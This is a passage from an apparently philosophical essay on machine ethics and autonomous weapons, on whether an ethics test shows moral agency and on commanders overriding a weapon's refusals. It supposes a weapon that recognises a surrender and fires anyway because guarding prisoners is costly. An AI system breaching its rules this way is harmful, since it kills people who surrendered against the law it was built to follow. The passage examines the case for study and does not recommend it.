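Passing would not show that the machine was conscious or deserved punishment, so it would not satisfy Himma or Sparrow. It would be good evidence that the machine was an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. It would also make a breach by choice easier to imagine. If a weapon regularly recognised surrender and held fire, then one day recognised it and fired anyway because guarding prisoners was expensive, it would be hard to call that a mere malfunction. A weapon that cannot recognise surrender could not break the rule in that way.

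An army would have practical reasons to distrust such a weapon. Enemy soldiers could fake a surrender to stop it from firing, and it might refuse lawful orders by mistake. Commanders would probably want a way to override it. A record of an officer overriding a refusal just before a strike would at least show who had decided to go ahead.
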